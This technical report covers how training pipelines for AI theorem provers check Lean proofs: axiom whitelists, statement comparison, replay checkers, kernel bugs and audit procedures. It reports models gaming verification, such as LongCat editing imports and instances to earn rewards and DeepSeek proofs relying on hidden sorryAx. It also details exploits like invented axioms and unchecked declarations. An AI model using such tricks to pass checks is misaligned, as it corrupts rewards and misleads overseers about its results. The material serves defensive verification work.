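Another approach, suggested by Böving and Carneiro, is to bundle the answer and its proof into a single object whose type states the condition that the answer must satisfy. The checker then has only one blank and one type to compare. Rute thought this would become awkward very quickly, and Carneiro agreed that it doesn't work well for definitions that apply at several universe levels. It also doesn't stop an answer that restates the problem.

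### Added lemmas and submissions in several files

Long proofs rarely follow the layout of the reference file. Patel posted a solution to a 1968 olympiad problem in which the agent had added lemmas and reordered the file in a natural way. SafeVerify can check such files because it looks up each of the target's declarations by name, wherever they appear. It also allows extra lemmas and definitions that use only permitted axioms and satisfy any ban on partial or unsafe definitions. Rute criticized a different checker for requiring all definitions to go in one place, whether the statement needed them or only the proof did. He thought this too restrictive for proofs that introduce many definitions.

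Submissions in several files are harder to check. Pantograph's checker can't compare them. Aniva believed that doing so would require importing two projects with the same name at once. By default, AXLE replaces the submission's imports with a standard header. This keeps the preloaded copy of Mathlib usable, but a proof that depends on the model's own extra files won't compile. SafeVerify needs an additional rule about which imports to trust. GasStationManager suggested trusting a short list of imports, such as Mathlib, and replaying everything else. Carneiro warned that an imported file can also contain code that runs as soon as the checker loads it, in which case replaying the file's declarations afterwards is not enough.

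Comparator avoids both problems by reading an exported text version of the submission and its imports. In lean-eval, a model can add any number of files under the `Submission` directory. The trusted files include the reference file, the bridge, the build settings and comparator's configuration. The configuration needs as much protection as the reference file, because a model that could edit it might remove the theorem from the list of theorems to check or add an axiom to the permitted ones.

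### Where the reference file comes from

Every comparison depends on the reference file being correct, and comparator also depends on everything that file imports being trustworthy. The Lean Language Reference tells users to write the statement in a trusted environment before giving comparator the proposed proof.

Proofs now run to thousands of lines, and Rute wanted a tool that would extract from the model's output the final theorem and the definitions it needs, so that people would have only a page or so to read. Böving replied, in Rute's thread on the new verifier, that generating reference files from an untrusted source was "an easy trap for correctness". If the submission gives `+` another meaning, a reference file extracted from it will copy that meaning, and the comparison will not detect the change.

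An extract can still be useful if someone reads it. Rute recommended that Alexeev make one after the fact for his proofs of Erdős problems. The shorter file makes the statement easier to inspect, and comparator can confirm that the long proof proves that statement. The reader has to check any custom notation and instances as well as the theorem, because these can mislead.

If the theorem is easy to state, Rute's other suggestion is safer. Someone who hasn't relied on the model's file writes the statement from scratch, and the model's theorem is used as its proof. If the submission altered any notation, the two statements mean different things and the proof fails.

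In training, the equivalent is to compile each statement from the problem set before the model sees the problem, and keep the compiled copy where the model's code can't write to it. The same copy can be used for every attempt at that theorem. Rute expected many reference files to contain mistakes, which can't be found by checking that the proved statement matches the reference.

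## Restricting the axioms a proof may use

A submission can prove exactly the statement in the reference file and still establish nothing, because its proof may rest on an axiom that the model invented. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's language manual gives an example that assumes `False` as an axiom and uses it to prove that 2 = 5. Lean can't check whether a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. But it can list every axiom a proof depends on, so a pipeline can reject any proof that uses an unapproved axiom.

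### How Lean finds the axioms behind a proof

A theorem depends on an axiom if its proof cites the axiom, or cites something else that depends on it. The manual gives this example:

```
theorem simple_equality (P : Prop) : (P ∨ False) = P := or_false P
#print axioms simple_equality
```

The theorem states that "P or false" is the same proposition as P. Its proof cites only a library lemma, `or_false`, but the lemma's own proof uses `propext`, so the command prints:

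```
'simple_equality' depends on axioms: [propext]
```

To produce this list, Lean walks through the environment:

1. It looks up the theorem by name.
2. It finds every constant (a named definition, theorem or axiom) that the theorem's statement and proof term mention.
3. It looks up each of those constants and searches them in the same way, skipping any it has already visited.
4. Whenever it reaches an axiom, it adds the axiom's name to the list.

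Lean's code for this search (the collector) stores only a set of visited names and a list of the axioms found. It searches imported libraries as well as the submission. It follows the terms that the elaborator produced, not the source text, so it finds an axiom regardless of which tactic introduced it.

### What the three standard axioms assert

The usual whitelist has three entries:

| Axiom | Statement in Lean | Meaning |
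|---|---|---|
| `propext` | `(a ↔ b) → a = b` | If two propositions imply each other, they are equal, so either can replace the other anywhere. |
| `Quot.sound` | `r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b` | If a relation links two elements, they become equal in the quotient. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 13 become the same hour. |
| `Classical.choice` | `Nonempty α → α` | If a type has at least one element, this supplies one, without any indication of which. |

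Lean's developers describe the three axioms as known to be consistent, and ordinary mathematics requires them. For example, the rule that every proposition is either true or false depends on all three in Lean.

Adding further axioms because they look plausible is risky. The manual's example is the principle that, for a function that works on lists of any type, changing all the elements before applying the function gives the same result as changing them afterwards. This holds in some programming languages, where such functions cannot inspect the elements. In Lean, however, the standard axioms make it possible to define a function that empties lists of natural numbers and leaves all other lists unchanged, so adding the principle as an axiom would let Lean prove `False`.

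### Why banning the word `sorry` is not enough

Many pipelines try to exclude unfinished proofs by searching the source for `sorry`. This search misses tactics such as `apply?`, which can insert `sorryAx` without `sorry` appearing in the source. It also misses unfinished lemmas in imported files, and it can reject a valid proof that mentions `sorry` in a comment.

Checking the axiom list for `sorryAx` fixes these problems but still lets through invented axioms, which can have any name. In the discussion of Ren and colleagues' model, Rute recalled that his team's earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had found an axiom of `False` that the team had not checked for. A whitelist rejects such an axiom even if nobody anticipated it.

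Lean's own warnings can't reliably replace the axiom search either. In October 2025, Eric Wieser discussed an example in which two theorems each contained a `sorry` but Lean warned about only one. He thought Lean had probably reused an auxiliary theorem from the first proof in the second. The axiom search should catch this, because it follows the citation to the auxiliary theorem and from there to `sorryAx`.

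### The theorem must exist and its axioms must be on the list

The Lean community's guide asks that a proof's axioms be a subset of the standard three. They need not include all three, since many proofs use fewer. But the subset test alone isn't a safe rule, because the empty set is a subset of every whitelist. If a tool returns an empty list for a theorem that doesn't exist, the theorem passes. The full rule for a theorem *T*, an environment *E* and a whitelist *W* is:

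accept *T* only if *T* is in *E* and axioms(*T*) ⊆ *W*

A fault in Lean 4.19 showed why the look-up matters. While investigating DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof in May 2025, forum members found that `#print axioms` could report no axioms for a theorem that Lean had failed to add. Deming Xu reproduced this with a small theorem that claimed to prove `False`. It contained a `sorry` and a universe level that did not appear in its statement. Lean 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx`, but a release candidate of 4.19.0 reported no axioms. One suggested cause was an unintended side effect of Lean's parallel processing.

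Xu then tried to use the theorem to prove that 1 + 1 = 3, and the kernel rejected the attempt because it had no record of the theorem. The false result therefore could not be used to prove anything else. But the command had found the theorem's name, so a pipeline could have mistaken its output for a successful look-up. A safe look-up has to confirm that the kernel accepted the theorem, not just that the elaborator has its name on record.

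Dedicated checkers can have this fault too. In the forum thread *Checking axioms with leanchecker* (Wieser, 2025), which discussed adding an axiom check to the replay tool, GasStationManager pointed out that SafeVerify already had one. Zhu replied that SafeVerify used the same collector, which would return an empty list for the failed theorem. SafeVerify's separate look-up in the compiled file is therefore an important part of its defence.

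The invalid `apply?` proofs show how the two conditions work together:

| Case | Is the theorem there? | Axiom report | What rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply?` fault on Lean 4.9.0 | No | Unknown constant | The look-up |
| The same kind of proof on Lean 4.15.0 | Yes | Includes `sorryAx` | The whitelist |
| Failed theorem on the 4.19.0 release candidate | The kernel does not know it | No axioms | The look-up, if it uses the kernel's declarations |
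| Proof from an invented axiom | Yes | Includes the invented axiom | The whitelist |

On Lean 4.9.0, a script that only searched the command's output for `sorryAx` would have found nothing and passed the bad proofs.

The pipeline also has to reject proofs that fail the axiom check. Axiom (2026), the company behind AXLE, changed the service's `check` tool to report `sorry` and axiom findings as warnings instead of errors. A client that looks only at errors would therefore accept a proof that relies on an invented axiom.

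In Lean's newer module system, `#print axioms` doesn't work inside a module, according to The Lean Language Reference, so developers have to put the command in an ordinary file that imports the module. A separate file is a good idea anyway, because a submission can redefine commands for the rest of its own file. For submissions that may be hostile, the strict check should collect axioms from exported declarations in another process, as comparator does.

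A clean axiom list doesn't show that the kernel checked the proof, since code in the file may have added the theorem unchecked. It also doesn't protect against kernel faults. The July 2026 fault allowed a `sorry`-free "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

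### An audit of proofs found by tree search

In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* reported how much an axiom check could change a benchmark score. The researchers compared whole-proof sampling, in which the model writes independent attempts, with a tree search that breaks a problem into steps and directs more attempts at promising branches. Both methods made the same number of complete proof attempts per problem. The researchers added `#print axioms` and the theorem's name to each proof that compiled, then compiled the file again.

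DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had produced proofs on PutnamBench that passed compilation and a scan for `sorry`, but depended on `sorryAx`. Removing them had a large effect on its results out of 659 problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
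| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With whole-proof sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts appeared to solve five more problems, but the audit reduced the gain to one. More attempts gave the model more chances both to find valid proofs and to get an invalid one past the scan.

The audit covered three provers and four benchmarks. It found that no successful proof by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or the 7-billion-parameter Kimina model depended on `sorryAx`. The successful proofs by DeepSeek's model on miniF2F and the two physics benchmarks did not depend on it either, although the model sometimes attempted the same pattern there.

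Tree search produced more invalid proofs, but the researchers do not attribute this to the search method. At 128 attempts, the invalid share was nearly the same, at 44% for whole-proof sampling and 43% for tree search. At 32 attempts it was 31% and 41%, but one group had only 13 apparent successes, so the difference could easily be chance. The PutnamBench results also come from a single run. Search could still plausibly make the problem worse. It favours branches in proportion to how many of their attempts compile, so invalid proofs that pass the scan would lead it to make more attempts on the same branches. Running the search again with the axiom check included in its reward would test this.

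#### What the scan read

The paper's description of the scan is hard to reconcile with earlier tests. The paper attributes the scan to the Kimina Lean Server, which ran all the proofs, but also calls it a "source-level" scan for the `sorry` token. It doesn't give the code.

The same server had flagged the `sorry` in DeepSeek's Putnam A4 proof in May 2025. Zhu's thread shows that Lean 4.15.0, the version used in the audit, also printed the usual warning for a minimal proof of the same kind. A scan that read Lean's messages should therefore have caught the proofs in the audit. The most likely explanation is that the scan searched the model's source text, which contains `apply?` but not `sorry`. However, the audit used version 2.0.0 of the server, and a change in how that version reports `sorry` could also explain why the scan missed the proofs.

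The researchers attribute the invalid proofs to the Lean 4.9.0 fault and conclude that it persists in 4.15.0, but their own example suggests that the cause is the `sorry` that `apply?` normally inserts. For problem B5 of the 1997 Putnam, Lean listed `sorryAx` alongside the three standard axioms, so the theorem had entered the environment. Under the old fault, it would have been missing. If `apply?` is the cause, upgrading Lean won't help, but the axiom check will, and reading Lean's warnings should too.

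The researchers describe their audit as "kernel-level", but `#print axioms` lists the axioms a recorded proof uses without running the kernel again. That was enough to expose these proofs, because nothing hid their dependence on `sorryAx`.

### Whether to allow `native_decide`

A pipeline should reject `sorryAx`. The main choice is whether to allow `native_decide`, a tactic for statements that a finite calculation can settle, such as the Lean manual's example that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The ordinary `decide` tactic makes Lean work through the calculation in its logic, while `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and records the answer as an axiom. This can be much faster, but the proof then relies on both Lean's compiler and the code that ran being correct.

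GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, ran SafeVerify on the published miniF2F solutions of the 2025 version of Kimina-Prover. Eleven used `native_decide`, and all the others passed. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, later audited the 72-billion-parameter model's published proofs. Under a strict whitelist, 186 of the 197 proofs passed, and the 11 that failed were exactly those that used `native_decide`. All 197 passed when the whitelist also included the compiler axioms.

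The test half of miniF2F has 244 problems, so the choice of whitelist could change the model's score by up to 4.5 percentage points. The choice made no difference to DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs, because all 438 passed the strict list. That count is consistent with the original 439 minus the invalid `apply?` proof, which DeepSeek had removed.

#### The case for allowing it

A proof that uses `native_decide` can be legitimate. GasStationManager examined one such proof by Kimina with the help of an AI model and found that it only counted the elements of a small set. Banning the tactic can make a checker reject a correct calculation, especially if the kernel would need too much time or memory to repeat it. The valid DeepSeek proof that needed 17.8 GB shows how much memory such calculations can take.

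Some users have to trust the compiler anyway. GasStationManager wanted guarantees about programs that people would run, and a compiler bug could undermine those guarantees even if every proof were correct. Lean's own `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-length binary numbers, also relies on compiled code. The Lean Language Reference describes such specific uses as generally trustworthy because they depend on fixed code that Lean's developers have vetted.

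#### The case for banning it

General use of `native_decide` is harder to defend when a model writes the file. Lean lets a definition have a separate implementation for compiled code, and it doesn't check that the two agree. If they disagree, `native_decide` can prove something false. The user therefore has to trust every such implementation in the libraries and any that the submission adds. According to the same manual, lean4checker and comparator can't check these proofs because they have no access to the compiler. Allowing the tactic therefore weakens the strict check as well as the fast one.

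Recent changes to Lean also make it harder to write a whitelist exception for `native_decide`. Older versions recorded native evaluation through shared axioms such as `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. The manual for Lean 4.33.0 describes a separate axiom for each use of the tactic, such as `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1`. This lets a reviewer see exactly what each calculation was supposed to prove. But a whitelist that names only the old axioms will reject the new proofs, and one that accepts any name of the new form may admit an axiom that the submission itself declared under such a name. A pipeline that allows the tactic should check each axiom's statement and, ideally, repeat the calculation with code that the submission can't change.

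With the new names, a pipeline that bans `native_decide` by searching for `Lean.trustCompiler` may miss it, because that name may no longer appear. The search was also unreliable in older versions. According to Lean's release notes, the collector skipped axioms referenced by other axioms, so it could omit `Lean.trustCompiler` from the list for a `native_decide` proof until this was fixed. A strict whitelist should handle both cases, since it rejects any unapproved axiom the proof uses directly.

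The ban seems the better default for mathematical proofs by models in training. Developers can recover some of the rejected proofs by replacing `native_decide` with `decide +kernel`, which makes the kernel do the calculation and needs no compiler axiom. Calculations too large for the kernel will still fail. A project on verified software or large finite searches may have good reason to accept the compiler, but it should report proofs that rely on the compiler separately from those that use only the standard axioms.

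#### Why the rule has to come before training

GasStationManager thought it might be reasonable to allow `native_decide` if developers chose to before training began and understood the risks. The timing matters because a model rewarded for compiled calculations will learn to rely on them, and it may have little practice with other methods when a benchmark later rejects `native_decide`. On a hard theorem, a `native_decide` proof may be the only success in its group, so GRPO would reinforce it particularly strongly.

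If developers banned an axiom partway through expert iteration, they would have to remove the proofs that use it from the training data and return the theorems they proved to the unsolved list. Even then, the current model would already have learned from those proofs. Success rates from before and after any change to the allowed axioms would also not be comparable.

If developers choose the permitted axioms after seeing the results, they will know which rule gives their model the higher score. They should write the permitted axioms into the configuration before the first run, tell the model about any banned tactics in its prompt, and apply the same list when they report results. In the discussion of Rute's list for DeepSeek, GasStationManager advised laboratories to use the safest proof checking they could during training, even though it is slower, because fixing the problem after spending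 the computing budget would cost more.

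## Replaying proofs in a fresh environment and choosing which to replay

The axiom search reads the environment left after Lean processes a submission, and the submission's own code helped to build that environment. Metaprograms in the submission run in the same process as the elaborator. They can add a theorem whose proof was never checked by calling the internal function that adds declarations to the environment with the kernel's check turned off.

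lean4checker, the Lean developers' replay tool, has a test file that does this. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the file adds a declaration named `false` that claims to prove `False`. A tool that reads the environment afterwards finds an entry that looks like any other. A hostile submission could give such an entry the name and statement from the reference file. Its axiom list would be clean too, because a fake proof doesn't have to cite anything. The look-up, the statement comparison and the axiom whitelist would all pass it.

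An accidental bug can have the same effect as a deliberate trick. The Lean Language Reference mentions possible bugs in how Lean handles the kernel's state when it processes proofs in parallel or loads imports. Replay protects against both bugs and tricks because it builds a new environment and has the kernel check the declarations again.

### How replay works

1. **Compile.** The pipeline compiles the submission in a sandbox, and Lean writes the resulting declarations to an olean file.
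2. **Extract.** The checker reads each declaration's name, type and term from that file. It doesn't run the submission's tactics or apply its notation and settings.
3. **Load the imports.** The checker creates a new environment that contains only trusted libraries, such as its own copy of Mathlib.
4. **Send each declaration to the kernel.** Definitions and lemmas go in before the theorems that cite them. The kernel works out the type of each proof term and compares it with the statement, as it should have done during compilation. If any declaration fails, the checker rejects the submission.
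5. **Run the other checks.** The checker compares statements and collects axioms, preferably from the new environment.

For `one_add_one`, the kernel receives the statement 1 + 1 = 2 and the term that `rfl` produced, and accepts them a second time. For the planted `false`, it receives a term that doesn't prove `False` and rejects it. A valid proof passes even if its file turned the kernel check off, because the replay checks the term regardless of the file's settings.

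### What the three tools replay

| | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it replays | The chosen files, plus all their imports with the option `--fresh` | The reference file and the submission, without their imports | The submission and all its imports |
| What it reads | olean files | olean files | Text exported from olean files |
| Does it compare the statement with a reference file? | No | Yes | Yes |
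| Does it check the axioms? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it trusts | The format of the olean files, and any imports it doesn't replay | The format of the olean files, and all imports | The reference file and its imports, and the sandbox |

All three also trust the kernel. lean4checker has been part of Lean since version 4.28.0, under the name `leanchecker`. The manual recommends running it in a project's automatic builds, partly to deter simple attacks. `leanchecker` won't stop an attacker who can write a corrupted olean file.

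SafeVerify uses the same replay procedure and then runs its other checks on the replayed environments. According to its documentation, this order keeps any manipulation of the original environment from affecting the comparison. Users who also want to replay the imports have to modify the script.

Comparator rechecks Mathlib to protect against a false theorem hidden in the compiled library, but this doesn't show that the library's definitions are the right ones. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, users may therefore download a compiled copy of Mathlib only if they trust that nobody has changed its definitions. A training pipeline that keeps its own read-only copy gains little by rechecking it for every submission. It could replay Mathlib once, when it installs the copy, and then replay only the submissions.

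### What replay misses

Replay can't catch a wrong statement. In Rute's thread on a better checker, a proof with a redefined addition passed lean4checker because it was a valid proof of the altered statement. An invented axiom also passes, since the kernel accepts axioms without proof. lean4checker therefore needs to be combined with an axiom whitelist and a comparison of the proved statement with the original.

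Replay can also reject a valid proof if it runs under tighter limits than the compilation did. Since Lean 4.33.0, the option that limits recursion in the rest of Lean also limits the kernel, according to *The Lean Language Reference*. A submission can raise that limit in its text, but the replay tool reads only the declarations and may apply a lower one. The kernel also now rejects any whole number that takes up more than 128 MB of memory, according to *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), release notes from Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Operators can raise this memory limit through an environment variable, but they have to set it for the replaying process too.

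#### Kernel faults fixed in 2026

If a proof exploits a fault in the kernel, replay with the same kernel will repeat the mistake. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for nine actual or possible soundness bugs. Six of them, including the two July faults, appear in the notes for Lean 4.33.0. Version 4.33.1 fixed the other three:

- The kernel stored the results of equality tests and chained them together, so its answer to one test could depend on which others it had already run.
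- Its test for whether something is a proposition could answer "no" for a malformed term that it should have rejected, which switched off a later safeguard.
- A counter in Lean's runtime (the code that supports every running Lean program) could overflow and corrupt memory. The exploit needed at least 18 GB of free memory, so a lower cap on the checking process should have blocked it.

Each of the three faults could lead to a proof of `False`. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all of them after using the company's internal models to look for faults. Exploiting them requires a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check untrusted proofs but not to people who compile only their own work.

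The developers also found that Lean's portable Linux releases used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Bugs in that version could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP.

Comparator can send its exported text to nanoda as well as to the official kernel, which would have stopped some of these exploits:

| Fault in the official kernel or runtime | Fixed in | Effect on nanoda |
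|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check of nested data types | 4.32.2 | Did not have this fault, but a single proof could also exploit a separate bug in nanoda |
| Equality results that depended on earlier tests | 4.33.1 | Rejected both known exploits |
| Faulty test for propositions | 4.33.1 | Accepted the same false proof |
| Overflowing counter | 4.33.1 | Not affected |

The developers believe that Carneiro's lean4lean did not have the fault in the test for propositions. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that this kernel could check all of Mathlib and took 20% to 50% longer than the official one, so checking a proof with a third kernel needn't be very slow. Lean FRO (2026) lists another kernel, nanobruijn, and runs a site where anyone can submit a kernel. But every such kernel relies on Lean's logic being sound. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that users also have to trust the kernel's developers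 and the compiler or interpreter that runs it.

Lean's developers urge everyone on 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade. A training pipeline built around an old version also replays proofs with the old kernel, so it needs a second kernel more than an up-to-date pipeline does.

### What a strict check costs

Böving's run of comparator in October 2025 took 20 seconds on one core. He estimated that training would need each check to take about one second or less. Most of comparator's time went on compiling, exporting and reading the files, the steps he said give it its high assurance.

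Xin and colleagues later compared three checkers on 1,000 requests drawn at random from AXLE's production traffic, each pairing a formal statement with a candidate proof. AXLE's `verify_proof` tool checks the statement, the axioms and a few other rules, but relies on the kernel having checked every declaration during compilation. Xin and colleagues call it strict, but a training pipeline would use it as a fast check because it does no replay.

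All three ran on the same kind of cloud machine, with 16 processors and 128 GiB of memory, and handled four requests at a time. Each request had a 600-second limit. The researchers turned off AXLE's comparison up to definitional equality so that it would compare types literally, like the other two.

| Checker | Median time | Average worker time per request | Requests per second | Requests with a verdict |
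|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 9.2 s | 0.43 | 1,000 |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 37.3 s | 0.107 | 999 |
| comparator | 95.7 s | 151.3 s | 0.026 | 938 |

At the median, AXLE was about 10 times faster than SafeVerify and 99 times faster than comparator. In requests per second, it was only about 4 times faster than SafeVerify and 16 times faster than comparator, because some proofs are slow under any checker and take up most of the total time. Requests per second is the more useful measure for deciding how many workers to buy, while the median describes how long one person would typically wait for one proof.

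Comparator's median was almost five times what Böving had measured. He ran one proof on a fast desktop processor, while the cloud machine ran four at once. Differences in the proofs and in the size of Mathlib may also have contributed.

Replay itself may account for little of SafeVerify's time. For each request, the researchers' set-up compiled both the reference file and the submission, then ran SafeVerify on the results, without keeping Mathlib loaded in between. In their earlier test, starting a fresh Lean process added about four seconds at the median, so the two compilations could account for most of the 10.1 seconds. The comparison did not include a checker that kept Mathlib loaded and replayed only the submission's own declarations, which might be nearly as fast as AXLE.

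#### Why some verdicts differed

AXLE and comparator agreed on all 938 requests that comparator finished, but they rejected 880 of these and accepted only 58. The agreement is therefore much stronger evidence about how they treat failed proofs than about false accepts. If 5% of the proofs that AXLE accepts were invalid, a sample of 58 could still plausibly contain none.

AXLE and SafeVerify disagreed on seven of the 999 requests that both finished. AXLE accepted the proofs and SafeVerify rejected them, all for the same harmless reason. The files contained private helpers, which are definitions or lemmas meant for use only within one file. Lean stores a private helper under a name that includes the module name (the compiled file's name within the project). The researchers compiled the reference file and the submission as different modules, so the same helper had a different stored name in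 each. SafeVerify didn't find the reference file's version in the submission, so it rejected the proof. AXLE and comparator compared the theorem the user had named, which matched.

Those seven false rejects are about one in eight of the 58 proofs that AXLE accepted in this comparison. Compiling both files under the same module name should prevent them. Otherwise, a pipeline that uses SafeVerify could withhold rewards from valid proofs just because the reference file contains a private helper.

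AXLE has a known gap in that a declaration can be added without a kernel check. None of the 1,000 requests exposed this gap, but Xin and colleagues recommend adding a strict checker for hostile or external code.

The results also show why the fast check should come first. Comparator ran out of time on 62 requests, which used about a quarter of its total worker time. The counts imply that AXLE accepted at most one of those 62. If AXLE had screened the requests, comparator would have had 58 or 59 proofs to check instead of 1,000. At its median speed, checking them would take about an hour and a half of worker time, compared with the 42 hours it used.

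### Which accepted proofs to replay

Suppose a training step produces 4,096 candidates and the pipeline has 64 workers. The fast check takes 1 second, and 1,024 candidates pass it. The strict check takes 20 seconds, as in Böving's run. If the work divides evenly:

- Fast checks on every candidate: 4,096 × 1 s ÷ 64 = 64 s
- Strict checks on every pass: 1,024 × 20 s ÷ 64 = 320 s

Checking then takes 384 seconds for the whole step, compared with 1,280 if every candidate went straight to the strict check. This result depends heavily on the assumed 20 seconds. At comparator's median time in the AXLE test, the strict checks alone would take about 26 minutes.

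| Policy | Strict checks in this step | Added time | What happens to a proof that passes only the fast check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every success | 1,024 | 320 s | It earns no reward |
| One success in 16 | 64 | 20 s | It usually earns a reward, but the sample may reveal the fault |
| Final results only | 0 | 0 s | It earns a reward, and the fault may appear only after training |

#### Every success

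Only this policy keeps proofs that fail the strict check from being rewarded. How much it slows training depends on how long the rest of the step takes. In the time-limit experiments by Milikic and colleagues, each step had 1,024 candidates and 64 Lean workers, and took 1,050 seconds in total. About 630 candidates per step would have passed, and a 20-second strict check on each would have added roughly 200 seconds, or 19%.

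The delay can be easier to accommodate in expert iteration than in GRPO. GRPO can't update the model until the rewards are in, so the graphics processors may be idle during the checks. In expert iteration, developers train the next model only after collecting a whole round of proofs, so the strict checks can run on other machines while the current model is still writing proofs.

A faster strict check would also help. In Rute's thread on the new verifier, Jannis Limperg asked for one that preloads Mathlib and trusts its compiled files. In the example, cutting the strict check from 20 seconds to 3 would reduce the added time from 320 seconds to 48.

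#### A sample

Replaying a sample of proofs takes much less compute than replaying all of them, but invalid proofs outside the sample still earn a reward. When the sample exposes a fault, the developers have to find out how long it has been there and may have to return to an earlier version of the model.

A random sample of successful proofs will consist mostly of proofs of easy theorems, because these produce most of the successes. Under GRPO, a false accept does the most harm when it is the only success in its group. A sensible compromise is to replay every lone success before giving the reward, plus a random sample of the other successes. The random sample is still needed because a fault that the model has learned to exploit may produce many successes in the same group.

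#### Final results only

Checking only the final results can make a published score trustworthy, but it doesn't affect what the model learned. For example, all 49 proofs that DeepSeek submitted to PutnamBench passed SafeVerify, yet DeepSeek's smaller model had apparently learned to exploit a fault in Lean.

This policy makes sense when developers are testing a finished model and won't train on the results. During training, replaying every success is the better default if the step time allows it, and replaying only the submission's own declarations is probably fast enough for many pipelines. Comparator can then judge the final proofs. Rute similarly proposed using a fast tool for training and the slow one for benchmark results, complete proofs and contracts that pay for a proof.

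### Learning to satisfy only the fast check

If a theorem has invalid proofs that pass the fast check and are easier to write than valid ones, training will favour the invalid proofs. The strict check influences the model only if its result changes the reward or the training data.

Rute gave an example of how this could begin. A model is told that its tactics worked but the kernel rejected the proof. It then tries turning off the kernel check, and the proof passes. He thought this could happen so rarely that nobody would notice the model had learned it. He concluded that AI developers need a well-made, fast checker that shares as much as possible with the official tools, because otherwise they will train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's user-facing layer.

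The evidence from AXLE is only mildly reassuring. Xin and colleagues found no request that wrongly passed their fast check, but the sample contained few accepted proofs. They designed AXLE for cooperative users, who normally want valid proofs. Rewarding a model for passing the check can instead teach it to pass with invalid proofs, even if nobody intends it to cheat.

The kernel faults Selsam reported show that recent models can help find much deeper weaknesses than the one in Rute's example. Those faults came from deliberate adversarial testing, so they don't show that ordinary training on proofs would teach a model to find such faults. But they make it less safe to assume that an exploit is too difficult for a model to find. Replay would block the easiest exploit, adding an unchecked theorem, so the model would need a fault in the kernel or in the checker itself.

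### Why comparator has no fast mode

Limperg and Rute both asked Böving for a version of comparator that could run during training. Böving's idea was to treat every theorem from a trusted library as a whitelisted axiom, so the kernel would not need to recheck its proof. The kernel would still have to process the library's definitions, because later proofs may need to unfold them. Lean's module system already uses the same approach.

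Rute thought this sounded easy to set up, with little risk to soundness. The checker would have to take the library's statements from its own trusted copy. If it took them from the submission, it could accept a false statement under the name of a Mathlib theorem.

Böving gave several reasons for leaving such a mode out:

- Comparator should be the final judge, with "no trapdoor". If it had two modes, a claim that a proof had passed comparator would no longer have one clear meaning.
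- A second mode would make the program more complicated.
- The trick would discard most of what makes comparator distinctive.

Limperg replied that clear documentation and a secure default would deal with the confusion. He argued that if the official checker stayed slow, the complexity would move to an unofficial project that duplicated some of its functions. Niels Voss suggested that any fast version should at least have a different name. Otherwise, people might report that a proof had passed comparator when only the fast version had checked it, and a flaw in the fast version would damage trust in both.

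Böving was right to keep the final judge simple, but Limperg's prediction has largely come true. AXLE, which Limperg worked on, is a separate fast checker with its own code for comparing statements and axioms. It has a different name, as Voss wanted, but the ambiguity Böving feared has reappeared in the word "strict", which Xin and colleagues apply both to checkers that replay proofs and to checkers that don't. Anyone reporting that a proof passed strict verification should therefore name the tool and version, and say whether it replayed the imports, only the submission, or nothing.

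## Auditing accepted proofs and testing the checker

A failed replay shows that a proof is invalid, but developers need an audit to learn how it passed the fast check and how many other proofs passed the same way. An audit can also find faults that no replay would detect, such as a valid proof of the wrong statement.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes an audit prompted by a sudden rise in the share of training attempts that passed, around the 80th step of reinforcement learning. The pipeline checked that each file was valid Lean and that the target theorem's definition was unchanged. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, including imports, instances and helper lemmas, and was using these edits to get rewards for invalid proofs. The developers wrote a parser that converts each submission into a syntax tree and checks it for cheating. After they repaired the reward this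 way, the surge disappeared.

A parser is quick, but it can detect only the tricks its developers thought of. Full statement matching against a reference file would also catch a redefinition nobody anticipated.

### From a suspicious proof to a repaired pipeline

1. Choose which successes to read. The best candidates are proofs that show a warning sign and lone successes on hard theorems, plus a random sample of the rest.
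2. Reproduce the verdict on a clean machine, with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib and the same limits, but without any saved state from the pipeline.
3. Find the step that does the work by cutting the proof down until only the suspicious part remains.
4. Classify the fault.
5. Remove the affected proofs from the training data and from any reported scores.
6. Add the case to a regression set, a collection of test files that the checker must judge correctly after every change.

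Version differences make the second step easy to get wrong. In the discussion of Ren and colleagues' model, Xu compiled the invalid miniF2F proof and saw the usual warning about `sorry`, so Lean seemed to be working properly. Zhu inferred from the output that Xu was probably not using Lean 4.9.0, the version on which the warning was missing.

For the third step, RexWang reduced the fault to a false theorem about natural numbers, only a few lines long. Replacing `apply?` with an ordinary `sorry` then made the hidden error visible. An obviously false theorem is the right target because, if the trick still works on it, the checker is at fault. Otherwise, the original proof may be valid but strange, or its statement may be easier than the author intended.

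The repair depends on the classification. If the statement is wrong, the developers have to correct the problem set, because a stricter checker won't help. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that reviewing the dataset more carefully can't fix a kernel bypass.

Before removing anything, the developers should run the strict check on all their accepted proofs, because a text search will find only copies of the trick they already know. For this they need an archive that records each proof's training step and software versions. They can also use the archive to find which earlier model to return to if the exploit has spread.

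The regression set should include valid proofs that a checker might wrongly reject, such as DeepSeek's proof of `mathd_numbertheory_221`, which uses a lot of memory. If the set contained only invalid proofs, a checker that rejected everything would pass.

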